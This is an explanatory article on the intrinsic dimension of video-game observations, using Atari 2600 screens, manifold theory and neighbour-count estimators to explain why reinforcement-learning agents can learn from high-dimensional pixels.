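# Intrinsic dimension of high-dimensional observations such as video-game pixels, and its effect on learning

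## Pixels, game states and the cost of learning in many dimensions

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe how the items in a data set vary near any one of them. It can be much smaller than the number of values a computer stores for each item. For example, one screen of an old console game is stored as tens of thousands of values, but most of what changes between two screens is the positions of a few objects. The amount of data a learner needs can grow exponentially with dimension, so it matters a great deal whether that amount depends on the intrinsic dimension or on the number of stored values. Much of the evidence comes from programs that learn to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977, using only the picture and the score.

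### An image as a point in space

A greyscale picture with two pixels can be described by two numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel from 0 (black) to 1 (white). These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a square. A picture with three pixels is a point in a cube, and each further pixel adds an axis. Nobody can draw a space with more than three axes, but the same geometry applies. For example, the distance between two pictures is still the square root of the summed squared differences between their coordinates. The number of axes is the ambient dimension, written $D$.

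The Farama Foundation's *Environments*, which documents the software researchers use to run Atari games, lists three forms of observation. An agent can receive the colour screen, which is 210 pixels high and 160 wide with three colour values per pixel, or 100,800 numbers in all. It can instead receive the same screen in grey, which takes 33,600 numbers, or the console's 128 bytes of working memory. Those 128 bytes, with the fixed program on the cartridge, hold nearly everything the console needs to produce the next picture.

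The console has a palette of 128 colours, so 33,600 pixels can form $128^{33{,}600}$ different screens, or roughly $10^{70{,}800}$. Any game produces only a tiny fraction of them. Most points in any image space are meaningless noise, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025), and a screen picked at random would look like static on an untuned television.

Agents seldom work on the full colour screen. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) set the pattern that most later work follows. They converted each frame to grey, shrank it to 110 by 84 pixels and cropped it to an 84 by 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. They used a square because their graphics-card code accepted only square inputs. This leaves 7,056 numbers per frame. They then stacked the last four frames, giving 28,224 numbers.

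The frames are stacked because a single frame does not show motion. One screen of Pong, a simple table-tennis game, shows where the ball is but not which way it is going, and the right move depends on both. Several frames together give an approximate velocity, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so the network needs no memory to follow the ball. The agents in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) still use this format, with an input of 84 by 84 by 4.

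An example in the same paper shows why pixel count can be a misleading measure of information. In the game Venture, the player appears as a bright dot so small that shrinking the image in the ordinary way smooths it away. The researchers therefore first take the brightest value in each two-by-two block of pixels, which preserves the dot. Only a handful of the image's 33,600 pixels show the player's position, which is the information most needed to play the game.

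### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then changes and returns a reward and the next observation. In an Atari game, the observation is the screen or a stack of recent frames, the action is one of up to 18 joystick moves, and the reward is the change in score. Nobody labels the right move, and a reward may arrive thousands of steps after the action that led to it, so the reward gives much less information than the labelled examples used in most image recognition.

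*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) uses the term "state variables" for the set of quantities that determines the state of a physical system at any time. In Pong, these are roughly the heights of the two paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. The game program updates these quantities and draws a picture from them, and the agent receives only the picture. Mnih and colleagues point out that the task is therefore partially observed, because many different internal states look alike on the screen. Much of the literature calls the image itself "the state", which is harmless in an algorithm but confusing when the question is how many dimensions the state has.

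A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions given what it observes. A value function gives the future reward that the agent can expect from each situation. Usually a later reward counts for less than an earlier one, so that the return from time $t$ is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1. The method of Mnih and colleagues estimates $Q^*(s,a)$, the best expected return available after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. An agent that knew this function would only have to pick the action with the highest value. To approximate it, the method relies on an identity that the true function must satisfy:

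$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

In words, the value of an action equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the situation $s'$ that follows. The agent plays, compares both sides of this equation using its current estimates, and adjusts a neural network to shrink the difference. Learning to play therefore means fitting a function whose input is a point in a space of 28,224 dimensions.

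Researchers count experience in either steps or frames, and the two are easy to confuse. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) uses a typical set-up, in which the agent chooses an action once every four frames and the console repeats it in between. A stack of four observations therefore spans 16 frames, or about a quarter of a second. An episode ends after at most 27,000 steps, which equals 108,000 frames or half an hour of play. The 2013 agents trained on 10 million frames per game. At the console's 60 frames a second, that is about 46 hours of play if the total includes skipped frames, and several times longer if it does not.

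An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of interactions it needs to come within a given distance of the best possible policy. Sample efficiency addresses the same concern by measuring how well an agent plays after a given amount of experience. Generalisation is how well the agent copes with situations it did not meet in training. An agent can be sample-efficient without generalising. Atari games, for example, are entirely deterministic, and the Farama Foundation warns that an agent can reach a top score by memorising one good sequence of actions while ignoring the screen. Such an agent might learn fast without learning to interpret the images. The usual remedy is to make the console repeat the previous action instead of the chosen one with a probability of 25 per cent. This prevents plain memorisation of moves from working, but it does not test the agent on a level it has never seen.

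### The curse of dimensionality

Suppose a learner has to estimate a value function on the interval from 0 to 1 at a resolution of 0.1. It divides the interval into ten cells and needs an example from each. At the same resolution, a square has 100 cells, a cube has 1,000, and a $d$-dimensional cube has $10^d$. A learner that assumes only that nearby points have similar values cannot skip any cell, because an example in one cell gives little information about distant cells.

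At $d = 4$ there are 10,000 cells. An agent that makes 15 decisions a second could visit them all in about eleven minutes if each decision landed in a new cell. At $d = 28{,}224$ there are $10^{28{,}224}$ cells. Ten million observations could cover every cell in at most seven dimensions, and each additional dimension multiplies the number of cells by ten, so no increase in computing power will make up the difference at $d = 28{,}224$.

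Richard Bellman named this growth the "curse of dimensionality" in 1957. His problem was close to the modern one, because dynamic programming, his method for planning a series of decisions, also requires a value function over all states. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, calculated the size of a table that stores such a function. With $M$ possible values for each of $N$ state variables, the table has $M^N$ entries. At 100 values per variable, three variables require a million entries, which was beyond the computers of the day, and five require ten billion. Memory has since become much cheaper, but this makes room for only a few more variables, since each one multiplies the size of the table by 100.

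To get around this problem, they stored the value function as a sum of polynomials instead of a table, and kept only the coefficients. In five dimensions, polynomials up to degree ten need 3,003 coefficients in place of ten billion table entries. The method has to assume that a fairly low-degree polynomial fits the function well. The exponential count comes from assuming very little about the function, so a learner that can safely assume more needs fewer numbers.

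Assuming smoothness helps greatly when there are few variables, but it is not enough by itself for an agent that learns from pixels. A polynomial of degree up to five has 126 coefficients in four variables, but about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ in the 28,224 variables of a frame stack, far more than any agent could fit from ten million frames.

### Agents that learn from pixels anyway

Networks can learn a game from its screen, even though by this arithmetic the task should be hopeless. Mnih and colleagues (2013) trained a network on each of seven Atari games, using the same design and settings and no game-specific information. It beat all earlier methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three. It did so without the hand-designed features that most previous successes had relied on, and without first compressing the images into a low-dimensional description, as some earlier work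 on visual control had done. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported a larger follow-up, in which DeepMind's method, called the deep Q-network, outperformed earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached over 75 per cent of a professional player's level on more than half of them.

Those results are now out of date. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent that sees only raw pixels and acts through keyboard and mouse, trained on more than 10,000 hours of gameplay from 134 games. It finished the main story of the modern game Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and also completed an expansion that was not in its training data.

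Part of the explanation may lie in the networks. The 2013 network was convolutional, which means it slid the same small filters across the whole picture, so once it had learned to detect a pattern in one corner, it could detect it in another. This rules out a vast number of functions that a learner that works cell by cell would have to consider. The network also reduced its 28,224 inputs to 256 numbers before computing a value for each action. But a network can discard most of its input without harm only if most of that input is redundant, which depends on the images rather than the network.

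Xu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Neural Policy Mirror Descent for Policy Optimization*, find it surprising that a dimension of 100,800 does so little to hamper deep reinforcement learning. They offer a possible reason. Atari images share common textures, and the game renders them from a small number of internal quantities, such as the type, position and angle of each object. The cell count above assumed that an observation could fall anywhere in the cube. If a game's screens occupy only a thin, low-dimensional part of it, nearly all the cells are empty and the agent never has to learn about them.

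This is a special case of the manifold hypothesis, which holds that high-dimensional data from the real world tend to lie near a manifold of far lower dimension. A manifold is a set that looks flat from close up, though it may curve through the larger space. Manifold learning, a family of methods for analysing such data, rests on this hypothesis. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, gave the hypothesis a precise form that an algorithm can test, and noted that manifold learning had already seen two decades of intense work. They write that the low dimension typically results from constraints imposed by physical laws, and their examples include images of three-dimensional objects under changing light.

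The hypothesis looks promising for games, because a game program constrains its images at least as tightly as physics constrains a photograph. But the hypothesis only describes where the images lie. Even if they lie on a thin, curved sheet in a space of 28,224 dimensions, a learner that cannot exploit the sheet's shape needs just as much experience, and the value function might vary wildly along the sheet. This leaves open whether the few variables behind the screen explain why agents can learn from it.

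## What intrinsic dimension measures

The claim that a game's screens lie on a low-dimensional surface is useful only if "dimension" is defined for curved sets and can be checked against data. Two definitions are common. One counts the coordinates needed to describe the set near each point, and the other measures how fast the number of neighbours around a point grows with the search radius. They agree on smooth sets but can differ by a factor of two on images with sharp edges, such as those of a white square moving across a black screen.

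### Local coordinates

A circle of radius 1 around the origin lies in a two-dimensional plane, so each of its points has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$. But one number, the angle $\theta$, is enough to locate a point on the circle, because $x = \cos\theta$ and $y = \sin\theta$. The circle is therefore one-dimensional.

The angle jumps from 360 degrees back to 0 even though the circle has no break there, and any other single coordinate for the whole circle has such a jump too. Covering the circle with two overlapping arcs, each with its own angle, avoids the jump. The definition of a manifold therefore requires coordinates only near each point. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) gives the standard version. A set $M$ in $D$-dimensional space is a smooth $d$-dimensional manifold if, around every point of $M$,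 there is a one-to-one map, called a coordinate chart, between the nearby part of $M$ and an open piece of ordinary $d$-dimensional space, and the map is differentiable in both directions.

Their example is the surface of an open cylinder in three-dimensional space. Its points satisfy $x^2 + y^2 = 1$, with a height $z$ between $-h$ and $h$. An angle $\theta$ and a height $b$ locate every point:

$$\psi(\theta, b) = (\sin\theta, \cos\theta, b).$$

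A point on the curved side of a tin can be stored as three numbers, but two coordinates are enough to locate it on the surface, so the ambient dimension is $D = 3$ and the intrinsic dimension is $d = 2$. A chart flattens part of the surface, much as a label can be peeled off the tin and laid flat.

If a white square of fixed size moves around a black screen of 84 by 84 pixels, the horizontal and vertical position of one corner determines the brightness of all 7,056 pixels. The set of possible images is therefore two-dimensional, though it lies in a space of 7,056 dimensions. If the square could leave the screen on the right and reappear on the left, its possible positions would form a cylinder.

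### Counting neighbours

Coordinates are easy to find for a set built on purpose, but unlabelled screenshots don't come with any. The alternative is to pick one image and count how many others lie within a distance $r$ of it. When $r$ doubles, the count doubles on a line, quadruples on a sheet and grows eightfold in a solid. In general, it grows as $r^d$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, state this as the pointwise dimension, a notion they trace to work by Young in 1982. Write $\mu(B(x,r))$ for the share of the data within distance $r$ of the point $x$. Then

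$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

For points spread evenly around the circle, a radius of 0.1 contains 3.18 per cent of them and a radius of 0.2 contains 6.38 per cent. The share doubles with the radius, so the exponent is 1, which is the dimension of the circle. The quotient of the log share and the log radius approaches this limit slowly. It is 1.50 at $r = 0.1$ and still 1.17 at $r = 0.001$, because the share is about $r/\pi$ and the effect of the constant $1/\pi$ shrinks slowly. Comparing two radii removes the constant, so in practice the dimension is the slope of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius.

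*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) reviews the other main definitions. The box-counting dimension, for instance, is the $d$ for which the number of boxes of side $\epsilon$ needed to cover the set grows as $\epsilon^{-d}$. This is the same cell count that leads to the curse of dimensionality, but it includes only the cells that the data occupy. If the data have a density on a smooth manifold, all the definitions in the survey give the same number.

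### Four quantities that are easy to confuse with it

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the straight directions along which data vary most. The number of directions with any variation is the linear rank, and for a flat sheet it equals the intrinsic dimension. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) includes a set of test images that fill a flat $k$-dimensional space. Each image has $k$ squares with fixed places and sizes, so only their brightness can vary, and a linear method recovers $k$ very well. A second set replaces the squares with $k$ soft blobs of varying width. These images also have $k$ degrees of freedom, but no low-dimensional flat space contains them.

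Linear methods do even worse with motion. If the white square is shrunk to a single pixel, two images with the pixel in different places have no lit pixel in common, so as vectors they are orthogonal. The 7,056 possible positions therefore give 7,056 mutually orthogonal images, which span the entire image space. The linear rank equals the number of positions (PCA gives one fewer, because it first subtracts the average image). If all positions are equally common, the variance is also the same in every direction, so keeping 90 per cent of it takes 90 per cent of the components. A square four pixels wide has 81 by 81, or 6,561, positions, and the linear rank is also 6,561.

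Ettinger, Sarig and Yomdin, in *Linear versus Non-linear Acquisition of Step-Functions*, proved a limit on how well flat spaces can approximate the simplest moving edge, a line that is white up to some point $t$ and black beyond it. The family has only one parameter, but even the best flat space of $n$ dimensions has a worst-case error of at least $1/(4\sqrt{n})$, so an error of 0.01 requires at least 625 dimensions. Engineers who compress physical simulations face the same problem. According to *Model order reduction via Lie groups* (2025), the error of the best flat space falls exponentially with its dimension $n$ when a quantity diffuses, but only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for certain problems in which a shape travels.

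The embedding dimension of a set is the dimension of the smallest flat space that can hold it when bending and stretching are allowed. A circle is one-dimensional but does not fit into a line without overlapping itself. In the game Asteroids, the ship wraps round the screen in both directions, so its positions form the surface of a ring, which is two-dimensional but needs three dimensions. Hassler Whitney proved that $2d$ dimensions are always enough for a smooth $d$-dimensional manifold. Even the small gap between intrinsic and embedding dimension matters in practice, because a network that continuously compresses the ship's positions into two numbers must give at least two different positions the same code.

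Intrinsic dimension is also different from information content. Specifying one of the 6,561 positions of the four-pixel square takes 12.7 bits, and so does specifying one of 6,561 unrelated still pictures. The set of pictures has dimension zero, however, because nothing in it varies gradually. Dimension determines how fast the number of bits grows with precision. Recording the square's position twice as finely takes one more bit for each of its two coordinates.

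Finally, Li and colleagues use "intrinsic dimension" for the number of independent directions in which a network's weights must be free to move for training to succeed. This number depends on the task and the network as well as the images. Suppose one network must report whether the square is in the left half of the screen, while another must memorise a random label for each position. Both tasks use the same images, which vary in only two dimensions, but the second task needs far more independent directions in the weights.

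### What sharp edges do to distances

Take the four-pixel square and move it one pixel to the right. Four pixels go dark on its left side and four light up on its right. Each of these eight changes adds 1 to the squared distance between the two images, so the distance is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83. In general, a shift of $s$ pixels along one axis gives

$$\text{distance} = \begin{cases} \sqrt{2as} & \text{if } s \le a, \\ a\sqrt{2} & \text{if } s > a. \end{cases}$$

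For $a = 4$ and a square well away from the edge of the screen, the numbers are as follows.

| Shift in pixels | Pixels changed | Distance | Other positions within that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 4.00 | 12 |
| 3 | 24 | 4.90 | 28 |
| 4 or more | 32 | 5.66 | all |

Once the old and new squares no longer overlap, the pixel distance between the two images stops growing. An image in which the square has moved four pixels is exactly as far from the starting image as one in which it has crossed the whole screen. Pixel distance therefore shows how far the square has moved only when the move is small.

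For small shifts of the square, the distance between two images grows as the square root of the shift. An image within distance $e$ can have a shift of up to $s = e^2/2a$, so along one direction the number of neighbours grows as $e^2$ instead of $e$. In two directions, a shift of $s$ across and $t$ down changes $2(as + at - st)$ pixels, which is close to $2a(s+t)$ when both shifts are small. The neighbours within $e$ then fill a diamond with an area of $e^4/2a^2$, so their number grows as $e^4$, although the square's position has only two coordinates. The exponent is lower for a square only four pixels wide. In the table, the count rises from 4 to 28 while the distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, which gives an exponent of about 3.5, and larger squares come closer to 4.

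Donoho and Grimes (2005), in *Image manifolds which are isometric to Euclidean space*, studied the same effect in images without pixels, using a black disk on a white background. The distance between two images is the square root of the area that only one of the two disks covers. They showed that any path through such a set has infinite length. The pixel version makes this plausible. Four one-pixel steps add up to a path of 11.3, while the direct distance from start to end is 5.66. Splitting the same movement into a hundred times as many steps, on a grid fine enough to allow it, makes each step only ten times shorter, so the path becomes ten times longer. Donoho and Grimes conclude that moving an image with edges produces a continuous manifold but not a differentiable one, so the set has two coordinates but lacks the smoothness in the definition.

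In *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*, Wakin, Donoho and colleagues (2005) studied how a lack of smoothness affects the flat approximations that many methods depend on. They used PCA to fit a plane to images of a disk in nearly the same position. On a smooth surface, the plane would approach a fixed orientation as the neighbourhood shrank, but here it turned by about 30 degrees when they halved the neighbourhood. They also proved that, for a blurred disk, the angle the plane turns each time the blur halves approaches about 26.6 degrees as the blur shrinks, so the plane never settles. In images made of pixels the turning does stop, but only at the very finest scale.

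Schulte and Rügamer prove that if a map's output distances are at most a constant times its input distances raised to the power $\alpha$, the map can raise the dimension by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$. For a moving edge, $\alpha$ is one half, so the dimension can at most double. If a learner relies on pixel distances and needs $10^d$ examples in dimension $d$, an increase from 2 to 4 dimensions raises the number of examples it needs from 100 to 10,000, even though both dimensions are small compared with the ambient dimension of 7,056.

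### Changing the distance or blurring the image

The doubling comes from how distance is calculated. If the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between pixels, without squares or roots, a shift of $s$ gives a distance of $2as$, which is proportional to $s$, so the exponent for two directions is 2. More generally, raising the absolute differences to the power $p$, summing them and taking the $p$-th root gives a dimension of $2p$ for the moving square.

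An experiment in *Towards Microstructural State Variables in Materials Systems* (2023) agrees with this calculation. Its images show a circle whose centre can move in two directions. For pure black-and-white images, the estimated dimension rose linearly with $p$ and matched the true value of 2 at $p = 1$. With more levels of grey, the estimates for higher $p$ moved closer to the estimate for $p = 1$.

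Grey levels help because they allow soft edges. Suppose the brightness at the border of the square climbs from 0 to 1 over a strip $w$ pixels wide. A shift $s$ much smaller than $w$ changes each pixel in the strip by only about $s/w$. The two strips that matter contain about $2aw$ pixels, so the squared distance is about $2aw(s/w)^2$ and

$$\text{distance} \approx s\sqrt{\frac{2a}{w}}.$$

Distance is now proportional to the shift, and the neighbour count gives the correct dimension of 2. For shifts larger than $w$ but smaller than $a$, distance again grows as the square root of the shift, and the estimate rises towards 4. On a real screen the smallest shift is usually one pixel, so the blur must be several pixels wide for the estimate to be 2 over any range of distances.

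Donoho and Grimes found that blurring also makes path lengths finite, and that the ratio of two such lengths approaches the ratio of the distances the disk travelled as the blur goes to zero. Wakin and colleagues used this idea to locate an object by comparing heavily blurred images first and sharper ones later. In a noise-free image of 256 by 256 pixels, their method found the position of a disk to within a ten-thousandth of a pixel after four rounds. The images had shades of grey along the disk's border, so they contained information finer than a pixel. This is good evidence that the rough geometry makes the two coordinates harder to recover but doesn't remove them from the images.

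Jagged edges have a similar effect in less artificial pictures. *Metric Space Spread, Intrinsic Dimension and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) uses computer-generated images of a die, which contain no random noise. Their low resolution makes the edges rough, and this alone raises the measured dimension.

### A finite number of frames

Pointwise dimension is defined in the limit as the radius $r$ shrinks to zero. In this limit every finite set has dimension zero, so the definition is useless for a digital game. For example, the four-pixel square has 6,561 images, and no two are closer than 2.83. Any smaller radius captures only one image, a share of 1/6,561. As $r$ goes to zero, the numerator stays at $\log(1/6{,}561)$ while the denominator, $\log r$, goes to minus infinity, so the quotient goes to zero.

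Schulte and Rügamer apply the argument to the word fragments that language models take as input, but they exempt images, reasoning that light varies continuously and a digital picture is discrete only because of how it is recorded. This reasoning works well for photographs but is less convincing for an old console game, where no continuous scene exists behind the picture and the program may store positions as whole numbers.

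One parameter is always enough to describe the data, so it does not help to define intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of parameters that can do so. If the positions of the square are numbered from 1 to 6,561, row by row, one number identifies each image. But the numbering does not preserve which images are close together, since a square one pixel lower is 81 places further down the list. More generally, Binnie and colleagues note that a curve can pass through any finite set of points. They conclude that intrinsic dimension is a property of the underlying set from which the data come, not of the data set itself. Any estimate has to assume that this underlying set does not bend too sharply between the points.

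The alternative is to define dimension over a range of distances instead of in a limit. *Dimension Estimation Using Random Connection Models* (2017) notes that the way the neighbour count scales at a distance $\epsilon$ can itself define an "$\epsilon$-scale" dimension. One object can then have several dimensions. For example, the surface of a cylinder of radius 1 and length 1,000 is two-dimensional at short distances and one-dimensional at longer ones, because the share of the surface within distance $r$ of a point grows as $r^2$ when $r$ is 0.1, but as $r$ when $r$ is 50.

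Noise produces the same kind of change. Suppose a camera films the moving square and adds a random error of about 1 per cent of full brightness to each of the 7,056 pixels. Two pictures of an unmoved square then lie about 1.2 apart. At distances well below that, the pictures vary in 7,056 directions, and the square's motion shows up in the count only at larger distances. But a larger neighbourhood also includes more of the set's curvature. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) calls this the noise-curvature dilemma. Some researchers therefore no longer try to recover a true dimension and instead look for one that is sufficient to describe the data at their chosen scale. It is hard to see what else the term could mean for a game with finitely many frames.

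A dimension of this kind is most believable when it stays the same over a wide range of distances. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reviews several methods that look for such a plateau. Small sprites produce only a narrow range of distances. For the sharp-edged square, the distance grows from $\sqrt{2a}$ for a shift of one pixel to a maximum of $a\sqrt{2}$. The maximum is only $\sqrt{a}$ times the one-pixel distance, or twice that distance for a square four pixels wide.

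### Sets made of several pieces

A game might have a fixed title screen, a room in which one square moves, and a second room in which two squares move independently. These three sets of images have dimensions 0, 2 and 4. Together they are not a manifold, because a manifold has the same dimension everywhere. Each image still has its own pointwise dimension, but the average over all images is not meaningful. If half the frames come from each room, the average is 3, although no frame has dimension 3.

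Photographs may be like this too. Schulte and Rügamer cite 2023 work by Brown and colleagues, which found that images of different categories seem to lie on separate manifolds with different estimated dimensions.

The pieces can also touch, forming what is called a stratified space. *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the example of a room joined to a corridor, where the local dimension should drop from 2 to 1. The neighbour count does not always detect the join. At one point where the structure changes, it still gave a slope near 2.

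Objects that hide each other or slide out of view create irregular points in the set of possible images. While the white square is fully visible, moving it right changes the image at the square's left and right edges. Once the right edge has left the screen, the image changes only at the left edge. Wakin and colleagues show that the image's direction of movement through image space turns abruptly at that moment, by 45 degrees if the blur is heavy. They also rotated a cube, which has three angles of rotation, so from most viewpoints the image can change in three independent directions. When the cube is seen exactly face-on, the image can change in five, because tilting the cube forwards reveals a different side than tilting it back. Such viewpoints are rare, but a game that draws everything from straight ahead could produce them often.

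Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, looked for variation in dimension within an agent that had learned to collect two coins while avoiding moving spotlights. They ran it 250 times and collected about 4,500 colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels. The network internally computes a list of numbers from each frame, and they estimated local dimension by counting neighbours among these lists. The local dimensions ranged from 6 to 21 and fell into four clusters. They tended to be lower for frames with few spotlights and higher for crowded frames.

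The figures depend heavily on the range of distances. Some estimates reached 45 with a fixed range of radii, but almost none exceeded 21 when the researchers used the part of each curve between 50 and 90 neighbours. The figures also describe the network's internal representation, which need not have the same dimension as the screens. Schulte and Rügamer point out that the layers of most networks cannot raise the dimension of the data, yet the usual estimates do rise from one early layer to the next, so they cannot be tracking the true value. This is a reason not to read 6 or 21 as a number of degrees of freedom. It matters less for the comparison between sparse and crowded frames, because that comparison stays within one layer and each extra spotlight does add a position of its own.

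## Why a game frame has few degrees of freedom

The moving white square has two degrees of freedom because its position determines every pixel. Similar reasoning applies to whole games, because the picture on the screen depends only on the game's state variables. Drawing the picture cannot add directions of variation, except that sharp edges can double their number. Few of the state variables vary gradually, so the frames should have a low intrinsic dimension. Each step has exceptions. For instance, the bricks in Breakout barely weaken the argument, while camera noise makes it fail. The agent's behaviour can lower the dimension further, because an agent visits only some of the states that a game allows.

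### From the state to the picture

Let $s$ be all the state variables of a game and $x$ the frame it draws. Then $x = F(s)$, where $F$ is the rendering map, so the same state always produces the same frame.

A stack of four frames also depends on the state in this way, although it covers several moments. In a deterministic game, the state at the first frame and the three actions that follow determine the other three frames. With 18 joystick moves, there are at most $18^3 = 5{,}832$ sequences of three actions, and each gives its own function from the first state to the stack. Because the number of sequences is finite, the actions add no dimension.

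On the Atari 2600, nearly all of $s$ is stored in 128 bytes of memory, or 1,024 bits. Storing one screen pixel by pixel takes 235,200 bits, about 230 times as many. The memory can hold at most $2^{1024}$ different values, about $10^{308}$, while there are about $10^{70{,}800}$ possible screens.

Part of the state lies outside those 128 bytes. The processor and the graphics chip have small registers, and some cartridges had extra memory. The program on the cartridge never changes, so it cannot make two frames differ. The emulator, the software that imitates the console, can add a little more state. For example, it must store the previous action when it is set to repeat actions at random, an option that the Farama Foundation documents. These repeats affect which state comes next but not how a state looks, so they cannot produce a frame that the game could not otherwise draw.

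Memory limits the number of different frames a game can produce. This doesn't directly limit their dimension, but it suggests a rough ceiling. One byte has 256 values, enough for a horizontal or vertical position on a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high. A variable stored in half a byte has only 16 values, so it hardly varies gradually. So 128 bytes of memory can hold about 128 gradually varying variables at most, and a real game needs much of that space for scores, timers and bookkeeping.

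### Why drawing adds no dimensions

Suppose the state varies in $k$ directions. Dividing the set of states into cells of side $\epsilon$ takes a number of cells $N$ that grows as $\epsilon^{-k}$. Suppose also that the rendering map never stretches a distance by more than a factor $L$, a property that mathematicians call Lipschitz continuity. Each cell of states then becomes a patch of images no wider than about $\delta = L\epsilon$. The same $N$ patches cover all the images, and

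$$N \propto \epsilon^{-k} = L^k\,\delta^{-k}.$$

The factor $L^k$ may be very large, but it does not change the exponent. The number of patches needed grows no faster than $\delta^{-k}$, so the images have dimension at most $k$. With two state variables, for example, halving the patch width means halving the side of each cell, which requires four times as many cells.

Sharp edges break the assumption about stretching, because the distance between two images then grows as the square root of the shift, as it did for the white square. A cell of side $\epsilon$ becomes a patch of width $L\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Halving the width of the patches therefore requires cells a quarter as wide, and $4^k = 2^{2k}$ times as many of them, so the exponent can reach at most $2k$.

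The proof by Schulte and Rügamer works the same way but allows cells of unequal size. They also give a version for neighbour counts. All states within a distance $\epsilon$ of $s$ produce images within $L\epsilon$ of $F(s)$, so the share of images within $L\epsilon$ of $F(s)$ is at least the share of states within $\epsilon$ of $s$. A larger share at small distances means a lower dimension, so the dimension of the images is no higher than that of the states.

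These are upper limits. The images have fewer dimensions than the states whenever a variable has no visible effect, such as the velocity of the ball in a single frame or the position of an enemy that has left the screen. If the map also never shrinks distances by more than a constant factor, the images and the states have the same dimension.

The same rule applies to the processing that agents do before learning. Converting colours to grey, cropping, averaging neighbouring pixels and taking the brightest pixel in a block all stretch distances by at most a constant factor, so the 84 by 84 picture that the agent receives has no higher dimension than the original screen. Averaging also softens some edges slightly.

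The rule also fails when a timer runs out and an object vanishes, because a tiny change in the state then alters many pixels at once, and no constant $L$ can cover such a jump. We can fix this by splitting the states into groups within which nothing switches on or off, and applying the rule to each group. Schulte and Rügamer note that a finite union of sets has the dimension of its highest-dimensional member, so the jumps don't raise the dimension. But they can make it differ from screen to screen, as it did between the rooms with one and two moving squares.

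### Counting the variables in three games

One frame of Pong shows four continuous variables: the ball's horizontal and vertical position and the heights of the two paddles. A frame stack also shows the ball's velocity in two directions, which makes six variables, or eight if the paddles have speeds of their own. Allowing for sharp edges, the measured dimension could be as high as 8 for a frame and 16 for a stack, compared with ambient dimensions of 7,056 and 28,224. If the program lets the ball move at only a few fixed speeds, the velocities add separate sheets instead of dimensions, so the count for the stack is lower.

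In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) listed variables for 22 games by reading annotated copies of the programs and working out which bytes of memory hold which quantities. Their list therefore does not depend on guesses about what matters on the screen. Their counts for three of the games follow.

| Game | Positions | Score, lives and display | Miscellaneous | Total |
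|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Breakout | 3 | 1 | 31 | 35 |
| Space Invaders | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

The four positions in Pong are the same four as above, and the other two labelled variables are scores, which change by whole points. The labels have no category for velocities. Each of the 22 games has between 5 and 41 labelled variables, and roughly 190 of the 308 variables across all the games are positions.

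The totals are a poor guide to dimension, however. Breakout has fewer positions than Space Invaders, one for the paddle and two for the ball, though it seems to have five times as many variables. Its 31 miscellaneous variables include those that record which bricks are left. The dozens of aliens in Space Invaders move in formation, so two numbers are enough to place them all. That game's seven labels still cannot describe the whole screen, because a single miscellaneous byte has too few values to record which aliens the player has shot.

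In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) ranks the games in the opposite order, with about 5 variables for Pong, 15 to 25 for Breakout and 40 or more for Space Invaders. Norton counts spatial patterns such as the brick layout and the grid of aliens. Norton also reports that Anand and colleagues have 10 labels for Breakout and 14 for Space Invaders, but their table lists 35 and 7. The disagreement comes mostly from counting switches and gradual variables together. Without switches, a single frame has about four gradual variables in Pong, three in Breakout and four in Space Invaders.

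Anand and colleagues tested whether the variables can be recovered from the picture. They trained a network on 35,000 labelled frames per game to predict each variable's value, and scored it from 0 to 1, where 1 means no mistakes. On frames from an agent that played at random, it scored 0.94 on Breakout, 0.83 on Boxing, 0.68 on Berzerk and 0.52 on Asteroids. A single Breakout frame therefore contains nearly all the labelled information. The low score on Asteroids is harder to interpret, because the network may have missed information that the screen shows.

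### Bricks that are present or absent

Breakout begins with a wall of 108 bricks, which the ball removes one by one. Each brick is either present or absent, so there are $2^{108}$ possible patterns, or about $3 \times 10^{32}$. The bricks don't add to the dimension, because none of them varies continuously. For any one pattern, the frames form a three-dimensional sheet whose coordinates are the paddle's horizontal position and the ball's horizontal and vertical positions. Changing the pattern moves the frame to another sheet of the same dimension.

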